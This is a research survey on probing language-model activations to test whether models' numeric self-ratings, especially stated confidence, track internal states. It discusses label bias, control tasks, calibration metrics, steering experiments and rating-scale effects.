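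Medicine has a well-studied example of errors in labels passing into a model. Some American health systems choose patients for extra care by using predicted medical costs as a stand-in for need. White patients tend to cost more than equally sick Black patients because they have better access to treatment. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 predictors, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more high-need patients at every programme size they tested, and selected more Black patients.

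In a linear setting, leaving out a predictor provably improves estimates of the truth if, after accounting for the other predictors, it is related to the label and the truth in opposite directions. When the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, the usual advice to include every predictor still holds. A probe on a full activation vector includes everything by default, so its inputs carry information about the topic, the format and the user's mood as well as the state.

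In the datasets that *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) examines, adding people from a group with biased labels sometimes made predictions for that group worse. The effect could be bad enough that leaving the group out of the training data would be preferable.

That suggests training a probe where the labels are good and applying it elsewhere, which can work. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They trained probes on the correct labels from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The best method recovered 89 percent of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, even though the model was giving wrong answers. When the researchers trained probes on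 Bob's wrong labels and tested them on Alice's prompts, the probes didn't follow the model's correct output either.

On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the labels fit a probe for either one, as the researchers point out. In the middle layers the probes mostly learned the correct answer, and in later layers the outcome was less predictable. Self-ratings have a similar ambiguity, because a probe that predicts them may be detecting the state or only the digit the model is about to write.

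### Control tasks

A probe can also predict labels well because it is flexible enough to learn almost anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this while probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

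A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network did nearly as well on tags with no linguistic meaning. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6 percent, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with both tasks.

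*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind this measure that a representation can't contain information about random labels. Each random tag depends entirely on the word, and representations usually encode the word. One probing method in the paper scored 74.5 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

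For self-ratings, a control task could give each conversation topic a random number from 0 to 9 and test how well a probe learns those numbers. This would detect a probe with too much freedom for the amount of data, but not a biased label. If the topics in the test set are new, a probe can't predict their random numbers, so its $R^2$ on the control task is about zero at best. The probe's $R^2$ is higher than that by 1.0 for the biased rating and by 0.36 for the noisy rating. The biased rating scores better on this comparison because the user's mood is a real pattern in the activations, which a probe can find without memorising anything.

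### Information that a probe can decode and information the model uses

A probe may decode information that the model never uses. Belinkov (2021) identifies this as a main limitation of probing in a review of the method, *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by steering, or by deleting the information and observing what the model does.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to detect a property from BERT's activations, removed the directions the probe used, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common answer, then tested how well BERT could still predict words. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing, yet deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy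 at 94 percent. Deleting coarse parts of speech cut it from 94 to 62 percent, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deleting the property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

Repeating the removal matters because a model can store the same information in several places. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that removing a single probe direction deleted almost nothing. In one small model that tracked whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, a new probe scored 0.988 after the removal, compared with 0.987 before. Some representations looked irrelevant when Jiang removed only one direction, but after repeated removal, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy. Random deletions of the same size reduced accuracy by less than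 3 percent.

Even when a probe's direction affects the model, the model may use only part of it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of learned features and examined a probe for whether a statement is true. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer of true or false. Removing sets of such shared features changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers. Removing an equally large set that was important only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing a random set changed 1 percent.

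These tests catch a probe that reads something the model ignores, but they can miss the bias in a self-rating because the model uses the user's mood to produce the rating. Suppose the model computes the biased rating by reading $s$ and $c$ from their two directions. A push of length 1 along the state's own direction raises the rating by 0.6, while the same push along the biased probe's direction raises it by $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1.0$. A researcher who judged the two directions by their effect on the rating would again prefer the biased one.

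Martorell and Bianchi built probes for four states without using ratings. They found that steering along a state's probe can change a model's rating of that state even when the rating matches the state poorly. Steering moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, but the rating was more strongly associated with its own state's probe than with the other three probes in only 9.

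## Confidence ratings, which can be checked against right answers

Confidence is the best test case for self-ratings because researchers can check the ratings against whether the model's answers were right. With a few thousand questions, they can measure how well the ratings match how often the model is right. They can also train one probe on the ratings and another on whether the answers were right, and see whether the two find the same thing in the activations. For happiness or focus, they can train only the probe on the ratings.

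Comparing a model's ratings with right answers shows whether its confidence was justified, but a model can do badly on this check while reporting its internal state accurately. Suppose the activations encode an estimate of 90 percent and the model states 90, but it is right half of the time. The model has accurately reported a bad estimate. Ratings and right answers alone can't distinguish this from a model misreporting a good estimate, so the more informative studies also examine the activations.

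### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Its usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\, \lvert \mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m \rvert .$$

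Here bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives a confidence rating of 90 on 60 of them and gets 45 right (75 percent), and it gives a rating of 60 on the other 40 and gets 20 right (50 percent). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.13$.

Discrimination is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The model above has 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones, which make 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 900 pairs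 and the same rating in 1,075, so the AUROC is $(900 + 537.5)/2275 = 0.63$.

Ratings can be perfect on one measure and poor on the other. If the same model gave a rating of 65 every time, its ECE would be 0 and its AUROC 0.5. If it gave 99 for every right answer and 98 for every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1 and its ECE about 0.34. The second set of ratings would make far better labels, because a probe's weights and constant can adjust for a shifted or stretched scale, but constant ratings contain no differences for the probe to predict. Calibration matters when someone wants to read a rating as a probability.

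Real models show milder versions of this split. On trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues measured a lower ECE for Qwen 2.5 7B than for Gemma 3 27B (0.06 vs. 0.12), but Gemma had the higher AUROC (0.71 vs. 0.65). *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers, using five Qwen2.5 models and 842 questions. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.037 vs. 0.070), but sampling agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how much accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers.

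Stated confidence did well on ECE there because its scores stayed close to the average accuracy of 28 percent. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 28 percent chance of rain every day is well calibrated if it rains on 28 percent of days. But 13,121 of the 15,000 raw numeric ratings were 90 or higher. The comparison instead used verbal labels converted to numbers, which Ghosh and colleagues apparently first recalibrated for each combination of model and task.

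ECE also depends on how the researcher defines confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) calculated ECE twice, once using the raw probability of an answer letter as the confidence and once after dividing that probability by the total for all valid letters. The choice changed ECE by 0.149 on average, more than many reported differences between models.

AUROC has another drawback, which is that it depends partly on how well the model does the task itself. A model with clear evidence for its answers can more easily tell which of them are wrong. Psychologists handle this with meta-d′, which builds on d′, a measure of performance in tasks with two possible answers. If a model calls 84 percent of true statements true and 16 percent of false ones true, then

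$$d' = z(0.84) - z(0.16) \approx 1 - (-1) = 2,$$

where $z$ converts a rate to standard deviations on a normal curve. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal rater, using only the evidence behind the answers, would produce the observed ratings. Suppose the model gives a high rating to 59 percent of its right answers. An ideal rater with a d′ of 2 would then give one to only 14 percent of the wrong answers. If the model gives one to 36 percent of them, its meta-d′ is about 1. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5, so the ratings have lost much of the information that the answers were based on. A ratio above 1 would mean that the ratings drew on something extra.

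The standard calculation assumes a choice between two options, but most tests of language models offer four or ten options or ask for open-ended answers. Studies of models therefore mostly report AUROC, which is risky to compare between models of very different accuracy.

### How well stated confidence does

Small models' stated confidence is poorly calibrated on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. The models answered 16 to 29 percent of the questions correctly, and their stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.61 and 0.78. On easier benchmarks, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities and sometimes worse, so the overconfidence depends on the task as well as the model.

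Activations can contain information about correctness that the ratings lack. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7 percent of its trivia answers, and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.554. A linear probe trained on right answers and applied to activations at the last token of the answer reached 0.805. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that probes did better than ratings across three domains, nearly halving the calibration error on factual recall and logical reasoning. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes stated confidence as a yes-or-no filter for whether an output looks plausible, and its probes could detect that a model was working from corrupted input.

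These comparisons favour the probe, which was trained on thousands of right answers, while the model was not trained to rate its confidence. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each training question, counted the right ones, and fine-tuned the model to state a matching confidence. A first attempt used only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the target ratings were high, and AUROC fell to 0.509. With all 2,000 questions, AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. However, the model then stated only 5 or 95, and its accuracy fell from 57 to 50 percent. The successful run was an unplanned follow-up, so it needs replication.

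### A probe for the rating and a probe for accuracy

Miao and Ungar ran the most direct test of using stated confidence as a probe's label. In one prompt, they asked the model to solve a problem and didn't mention confidence. In another, they asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve the problem, and added the instruction "Do not solve the problem." In the third, the joint prompt, they asked for the rating first and then the solution. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, on questions from four benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions.

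Two ridge probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. One predicted stated confidence from the confidence prompt, and the other predicted accuracy from the solving prompt. Accuracy was the share of 50 sampled solutions that were right. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the confidence probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.85 on held-out questions and the accuracy probe reached 0.55. The cosine between their weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer, and two random directions in a space of that size would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

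The confidence probe predicted its labels very well, but its direction was almost unrelated to whether the model would answer correctly, as in the worked example of a biased rating.

Activations can carry overlapping information about accuracy and stated confidence even when the two weight vectors are perpendicular, so Miao and Ungar ran further checks. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence, and the two sets were about as far apart as random sets of the same size. Deleting the accuracy directions left 96 to 99 percent of the confidence probe's $R^2$, while deleting the confidence directions left 72 to 96 percent of the accuracy probe's. But the most closely related combinations of the two sets still correlated at 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers, so a probe trained on the ratings would carry a little information about accuracy.

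Miao and Ungar also built two difference-of-averages directions, one from high and low confidence and one from high and low accuracy. With the confidence prompt, the cosine between them rose to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative throughout and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem inflates the model's confidence on the questions it finds hardest.

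The timing makes that explanation doubtful. The joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, so the model had not yet done any written reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem, or preparation for solving it, reversed the relationship. Whatever the cause, ratings from the two prompts should not go into one training set, because they are related to accuracy in opposite ways.

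Steering confirmed that the confidence direction affects the rating. To build the steering vector, Miao and Ungar gave the model each question with eleven notes, some of which told it to be very uncertain and others to trust its reasoning. For each question, they then subtracted the low-confidence activations from the high-confidence ones. Adding the vector to Llama's activations on mathematics problems raised its average rating from 45 to 86, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18. Because each subtraction used activations from a single question, the vector can't contain the difference between easy and hard questions, and instead represents how confident the model will sound.

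They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each rating. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama. The steered ratings are useful to someone who needs calibrated numbers, but the improvement came from a probe trained on right answers, so it is not evidence that the model could report its accuracy unaided.

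Miao and Ungar conclude that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong and fails to say so. But the accuracy probe may instead detect hard questions from their wording. Ghosh and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained probes on activations from before the answer to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe at the earliest informative layer did no better than a simple classifier that used only the words of the question. Probes at later layers usually did better, and disagreement is a different label from accuracy, so the objection weakens Miao and Ungar's interpretation without refuting it.

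### When a model computes its confidence

Miao and Ungar asked for ratings before there was any answer to assess, whereas Kumaran and colleagues studied ratings of an answer the model had already given. Their main prompt contains a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and a request to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ends in a colon, and the model then writes the class. The model might work out its confidence at the colon, after processing the request, or it might do so at the line break and retrieve the result later. The request comes after the line break, so any confidence at the line break must have formed before the model received the request.

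They ran five kinds of intervention, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The first was steering. They averaged the activations for the 25 correct answers with the highest confidence and for the 25 with the lowest, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering direction. They used only correct answers so that the direction wouldn't also reflect correctness. Adding the direction at the line break after the answer changed the rating most at layers 21 to 25, and adding it at the colon changed it most at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer had no effect. So the model's rating is sensitive to activity right after the answer, and this sensitivity appears at earlier layers than the sensitivity to activity at the colon.

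Kumaran and colleagues used patching to test whether the line break holds enough information to support a rating. They first replaced the answer's tokens with an average over many answers, which lowered confidence to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. The recovery was only partial, but the damaged answer was still disrupting every other position.

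Noising tested whether the ratings depend on the activations at the line break. Replacing those activations with an average disrupted the ratings somewhat, which suggests that the model uses this information but can also produce a rating in other ways.

To rule out the possibility that these results reflect the content of the answer, the researchers copied the line-break activations from one question into another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between answers with similar confidence controlled for the general disturbance of swapping activations. The line-break activations therefore carry information about confidence that transfers between questions.

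Researchers traced the route by blocking attention between chosen positions. Attention is the process by which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21 percent, mostly at layers 30 to 36, and stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20 percent, at layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers fits information moving from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct link from colon to line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens between them.

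The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, and on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping worked at the line break, but noising had no effect. Information about confidence was spread across the written reasoning, so the model apparently did not need the line break.

### Where to read the activations

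For a rating of a finished answer, these experiments favour using middle-layer activations from the first token after the answer. Those activations contain the state that feeds the rating, and the rating question cannot yet have influenced them. In late layers at the colon, a probe may only be detecting the rating that the model is about to write. Before the answer, the model can assess only the question. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also supports probing after the answer, since at most layers its probes were better calibrated with activations from after the solution than from before it.

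A high $R^2$ is not enough to identify the right token position. Probes could also predict Gemma's stated confidence from the token after the line break, where steering, patching and noising had no effect. When a model writes out its reasoning, there may be no single best token, so comparing several tokens along the reasoning would be safer. It is unclear whether any of this applies to ratings of happiness or focus, which do not assess a particular answer.

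### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

If a model forms a confidence signal right after answering, we still need to know what that signal estimates. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini Flash 3. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a later prompt, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". The first prompt did not mention this choice.

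The ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. The probability that a model gave to its chosen option showed no such gap. In the four models that did not reason in writing, this probability also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80.

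A gap like this could arise even if the rating were purely an estimate of correctness. For example, if the model withheld every answer rated below 60, the rating would predict the decision perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating explained by the option probability and tested the remainder. It still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

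That test doesn't fully exclude the simpler account. If the model's internal estimate of being right contains random mistakes, and both the rating and the decision depend on that estimate, the mistakes would remain after the subtraction. They would predict the decision but be unrelated to correctness, and the rating would accurately reflect a poor estimate. Random mistakes would not easily explain the combinations in which the remainder was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, with an AUROC as low as 0.40. Kumaran also accepts that a signal can count as confidence without matching the truth well.

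The activations show the same imbalance. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe read right after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. The cosine between the two probes' directions was −0.01. Probes read before the answer reached only 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal appeared after the model had answered. Kumaran then took a steering direction for stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the direction for option probability. Steering along the remainder still changed how often the model withheld its answer.

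Overconfidence also seems to depend on who is presented as having written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented a model's answer as though the user had written it, and calibration improved by up to 26 percent. If the model were only estimating correctness, it should rate the same answer the same way whoever gave it. Instead the ratings fell, as they would if they partly reflected commitment to the model's own answer.

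### Several quantities under one name

The studies seem to disagree. Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as the product of sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar find it nearly unrelated to accuracy. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated and internal confidence across 30 models and eight classification tasks.

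The last result conflicts least with the others, because "internal confidence" there means the probability of the chosen option. Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38 percent. A rating can therefore depend on an internal state but be only weakly related to token probabilities. Narrow ranges also lower the correlation. In models trained to follow instructions, stated and internal confidence were both often near the top of their scales, leaving little variation to compare. Those models also had a higher ECE than base models (0.287 compared with 0.191), although their correlation was if anything slightly higher.

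Pooling can hide how weak the relationship is. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each measure within each combination of model, task and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.48. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, the correlation between stated confidence and a probe rose from 0.086 to 0.83 after recalibration within each combination of model and task, mostly because some combinations were harder than others. A probe trained on ratings pooled from many tasks could predict those ratings well by recognising the task.

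Miao and Ungar's results are harder to reconcile with those of Kumaran and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Miao and Ungar asked about the chance of solving a problem before any attempt, and reported the detailed geometry for a base model. Kumaran and colleagues asked about a particular answer, and studied a model trained to follow instructions. A later experiment by Kumaran connects the two studies, since it revealed nearly perpendicular directions for commitment and correctness at the position where Kumaran and colleagues had located the confidence signal. The claim that most needs revision is that this signal evaluates the quality of the answer. It tracks quality to some extent, with an AUROC of about 0.7, but it seems to reflect more strongly the model's readiness to keep the answer. Asking one model both kinds of question, and reading its activations before and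 after the answer, would show how much of the disagreement is due to timing.

Stated confidence looks like a reasonable label for training a probe to predict whether a model will stand by its answer, but a poor one for predicting whether the answer is right. Because answers can be checked, a researcher who wants to predict correctness can instead train the probe on whether each answer is right.

Even right-or-wrong labels don't fully determine what a probe measures. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on whether a model's first answers were right, then kept the probe fixed while a simulated user replied and the model answered again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output rose when the model switched to the right answer, but it also rose when the model repeated a wrong one, as it did for 79 of the 80 distinct questions that the model got wrong twice. On first answers, the probe could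 have relied on a signal of commitment that usually accompanied being right, and the follow-up separated commitment from correctness. Llama-3-8B behaved similarly once Tran had trimmed its answers, but the pattern did not hold on new questions for four other models.

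## Round numbers, unused values and unequal steps

The calculations so far assume that a model that wrote 95 could as easily have written 93, and that the step from 90 to 95 means the same as the step from 50 to 55. The first assumption is clearly false for models, and the second is hard to test even in people.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested how much confidence ratings depend on the scale in the question. They gave 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 1,319 mathematics problems and 817 questions about common misconceptions to six models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two each from the LLaMA 4 and Qwen3 families. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence with a whole number. Dai and Wang varied how fine the scale was, where it started and whether its limits were round numbers, but the lowest value always meant no confidence at all and the highest meant absolute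 certainty.

### Favourite numbers

On the usual scale from 0 to 100, Gemini gave 68.4 percent of its answers a rating of 100, and GPT-5.2 gave 42.1 percent of its answers a 95. Both LLaMA models gave 90 most often. Each model's three most common values made up 78.2 to 92.1 percent of its ratings, and the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Each model's most common rating was the same for all three sets of questions, which suggests a habit. Gemini was right on only 79 percent of the answers it rated 100. Because the most common rating varies between models, differences in their average ratings partly reflect these habits.

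Ratings that use only a few values can still track a model's internal state closely. If a normally distributed state determined the rating without error, and the model used three evenly spaced values equally often, the ratings would correlate with the state at 0.89. If it used the three values 68, 20 and 12 percent of the time, the correlation would be 0.80. The number of values matters less than whether the state determines which one the model writes, and the altered scales give some evidence on this.

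### What happens when the scale changes

Dai and Wang compared scales by the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which measures how much of the information behind the answers is reflected in the ratings. To calculate meta-d′, they counted a rating as high if it was above a fixed point, either 90 or 95 percent of the way up the scale.

The ratio was highest on a scale from 0 to 20 for all six models and for a seventh, Llama-3-8B. It averaged 0.82 on that scale, compared with 0.76 on 0 to 100 and 0.70 on 0 to 5. The gain over 0 to 100 ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama-3-8B. The gain was the same with and without random sampling for the two models tested both ways.

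On the general-knowledge questions, the share of GPT-5.2's ratings that were multiples of five fell from 94.2 percent on the 0 to 100 scale to 61.3 percent on the 0 to 20 scale. This doesn't show that the model stopped favoring round numbers, because the 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100 match the 21 points on the 0 to 20 scale. For example, 95 out of 100 is the same level as 19 out of 20.

Raising the lower bound to 20 made no significant difference, but a scale from 60 to 100 lowered the ratio by 0.16 to 0.23. The middle 90 percent of GPT-5.2's ratings covered 12.4 percent of the 0 to 100 scale but only 7.2 percent of the 60 to 100 scale, or about 3 points. They would have covered 31 percent of the shorter scale if the numbers had stayed the same, and 12.4 percent if they had been rescaled to fit, so the ratings were closer together than either case would produce. Part of the lower ratio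 may also come from the measure, because the 90 percent mark is 90 on the first scale and 96 on the second, so a rating of 95 counts as high on the first and low on the second.

The preference for round numbers is clearest on scales with unusual ranges. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five still made up 71 to 83 percent of ratings, although only 15 of the 74 permitted values are multiples of five. The ratio fell by 0.06 to 0.09. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9 and 21 percent of ratings were outside the permitted range by more than 5 percent of its width. Even lowering the top of the scale from 100 to 97 reduced the ratio by 0.02 in every model.

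A rating outside the range is a misuse of the scale in the question. Ratings inside it are harder to judge because people round numbers too. The ratio stayed at 0.40 or above even on the scale from 3 to 38, so the ratings still carried information about which answers were right. Models seem to match their confidence to a few familiar numbers and to adjust poorly when those numbers don't suit the range.

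Dai and Wang attribute the round ratings to how common round numbers are in training text. As evidence, they report that two open models gave most of their next-token probability to multiples of five. But the models wrote their most probable token, so the probabilities had to match the ratings. The study also did not measure how often numbers occur in training text.

Some of the published figures also conflict. On the misconception questions, Gemini rated 69.8 percent of its answers at 100 and was right on 75 percent of those, compared with 70 percent overall. About 58 percent of its wrong answers therefore had the top rating. Even if it had ordered all its other answers perfectly, its AUROC could not exceed 0.64, and the limit is lower for the other two sets of questions, yet the reported average is 0.79. Other evidence, including the raw ratings that Ghosh and colleagues collected, supports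 the clustering, but the advantage of the 0 to 20 scale needs replication.

Research on people gives some idea of how many scale points are useful. For *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) had 149 people rate five aspects of a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and on a 0-to-100 scale. When 129 of them repeated the questionnaire one to three weeks later, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.86 to 0.89 for scales with 2 to 4 points. The correlation peaked at 0.94 for 8 and 9 points and was 0.90 for the 0-to-100 scale. Correlations with an overall rating of the service were 0.82 to 0.85 for the shortest scales and 0.87 to 0.89 for all the others, but none of these differences was significant.

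People therefore seem to lose some information on very short scales and to be only slightly less consistent on unnecessarily fine ones. Dai and Wang contrast their result with a best length of 5 to 7 points for people, but Preston and Colman did not find that such short scales were best. Neither study suggests that 101 values are better than about 10 or 20.

### What the expected digit recovers

Ratings from 0 to 9 cluster as well. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026), an earlier version of the study by Martorell and Bianchi, LLaMA 3.2 3B rated its focus during 40 conversations. From the fourth turn to the tenth, the most probable digit was the same in every conversation. A probe can learn nothing from identical labels, but the expected digit can still vary when the most probable digit does not.

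Martorell and Bianchi later found almost no difference in spread between the expected digit and a sampled one when they sorted all the readings from their eight models into the same ten bins. The earlier version suggests a much wider spread for the expected digit, with an entropy of 3.1 to 3.7 bits compared with 0.68 to 2.1 for sampled digits. Entropy, the measure of spread here, is 0 bits when every rating is the same, 1 bit when two values are equally common and 3.32 bits when ten are. An entropy above 3.32 therefore requires more than ten bins, and finer bins automatically raise the entropy of a continuous quantity.

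| State | Entropy in bits: sampled digit | Entropy in bits: expected digit | Correlation with probe: most probable digit | Correlation with probe: sampled digit | Correlation with probe: expected digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 1.35 | 1.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Interest | 1.17 | 1.18 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Focus | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Impulsiveness | 1.69 | 1.54 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

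The most probable digit had a narrower spread, with an entropy of 0.53 to 1.06 bits. Sampled and expected digits varied by similar amounts, but some of the variation in sampled digits was chance. The expected digit correlated best with the probe because it excludes this chance variation and reflects small shifts in probability that don't show up in the most probable digit.

A wide spread doesn't show that a model has graded knowledge of its state. Impulsiveness has the widest spread in the table, yet its expected digit has the lowest correlation with the probe. A model might divide its probability between 5 and 7 because both are common answers to such questions in its training text. If long conversations made 7 more likely regardless of the model's state, the expected digit would rise smoothly with length and look like a graded report. Distinguishing this effect from graded knowledge requires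 evidence other than the rating itself.

Using the expected digit also assumes that the scale's steps are equal. For example, treating an even split of probability between 4 and 6 as a 5 makes sense only if 5 represents a state halfway between the other two.

### Ordinal and interval scales

On an ordinal scale, a higher number means more of something, but the size of the difference is undefined. On an interval scale, equal steps also stand for equal differences. When happiness is rated from 0 to 9, the step from 7 to 8 may not cover as much happiness as the step from 2 to 3. Comparing ranks requires only an ordinal scale, while averages and squared errors treat the steps as equal. *A Happy Probability* (2024), an essay on human ratings of feelings, argues that the useful question is how close the steps are to equal.

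Unequal steps can reverse a comparison of averages without changing the ratings or their order. Suppose a model rates its happiness as 6 after each of two coding tasks, and as 2 and 9 after two personal conversations. Coding has the higher average, 6 compared with 5.5. But if each step above 6 covers 1.5 times as much happiness as a step below it, a rating of 9 stands for $6 + 3(1.5) = 10.5$, and the personal conversations have the higher average, 6.25 compared with 6.

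Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this problem affects nearly all research that compares the average happiness of groups. A common statistical remedy, the ordered probit model, treats each answer as a range of values of an underlying, normally distributed happiness. Bond and Lang show that the model identifies the happier group only if both groups have exactly the same variance. Say group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The ratings are equally compatible with a happiness scale on which each value $x$ becomes $e^x$. On that scale, a group with original mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average of $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$, which is 4.5 for A and 6.9 for B, so B is happier on this scale. In the nine prominent areas of happiness research that Bond and Lang examined,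 the data failed the conditions for ranking groups without such assumptions.

Kaiser and Vendrik replied in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* that reversals require people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, and that the evidence suggests they don't. They also derived a test for whether relabelling the answers can reverse a result. To compare two groups, the researcher checks which group has the larger share of ratings above each point on the scale. If the same group is ahead at every point, no relabelling that keeps the answers in order can change which group has the higher average. In the example above, coding is ahead at some points and personal conversations at others, so a reversal is possible.

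Other evidence comes from what people do after giving a rating. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from three countries over four decades. A single number for feelings predicted later actions, such as leaving a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, better than a combined set of economic and social variables. The relationship between ratings and actions was also close to a straight line. This supports equal steps only if we also assume that the chance of leaving changes in proportion to the feeling. The data do at least show that the numbers carry information about more than the order of a person's answers.

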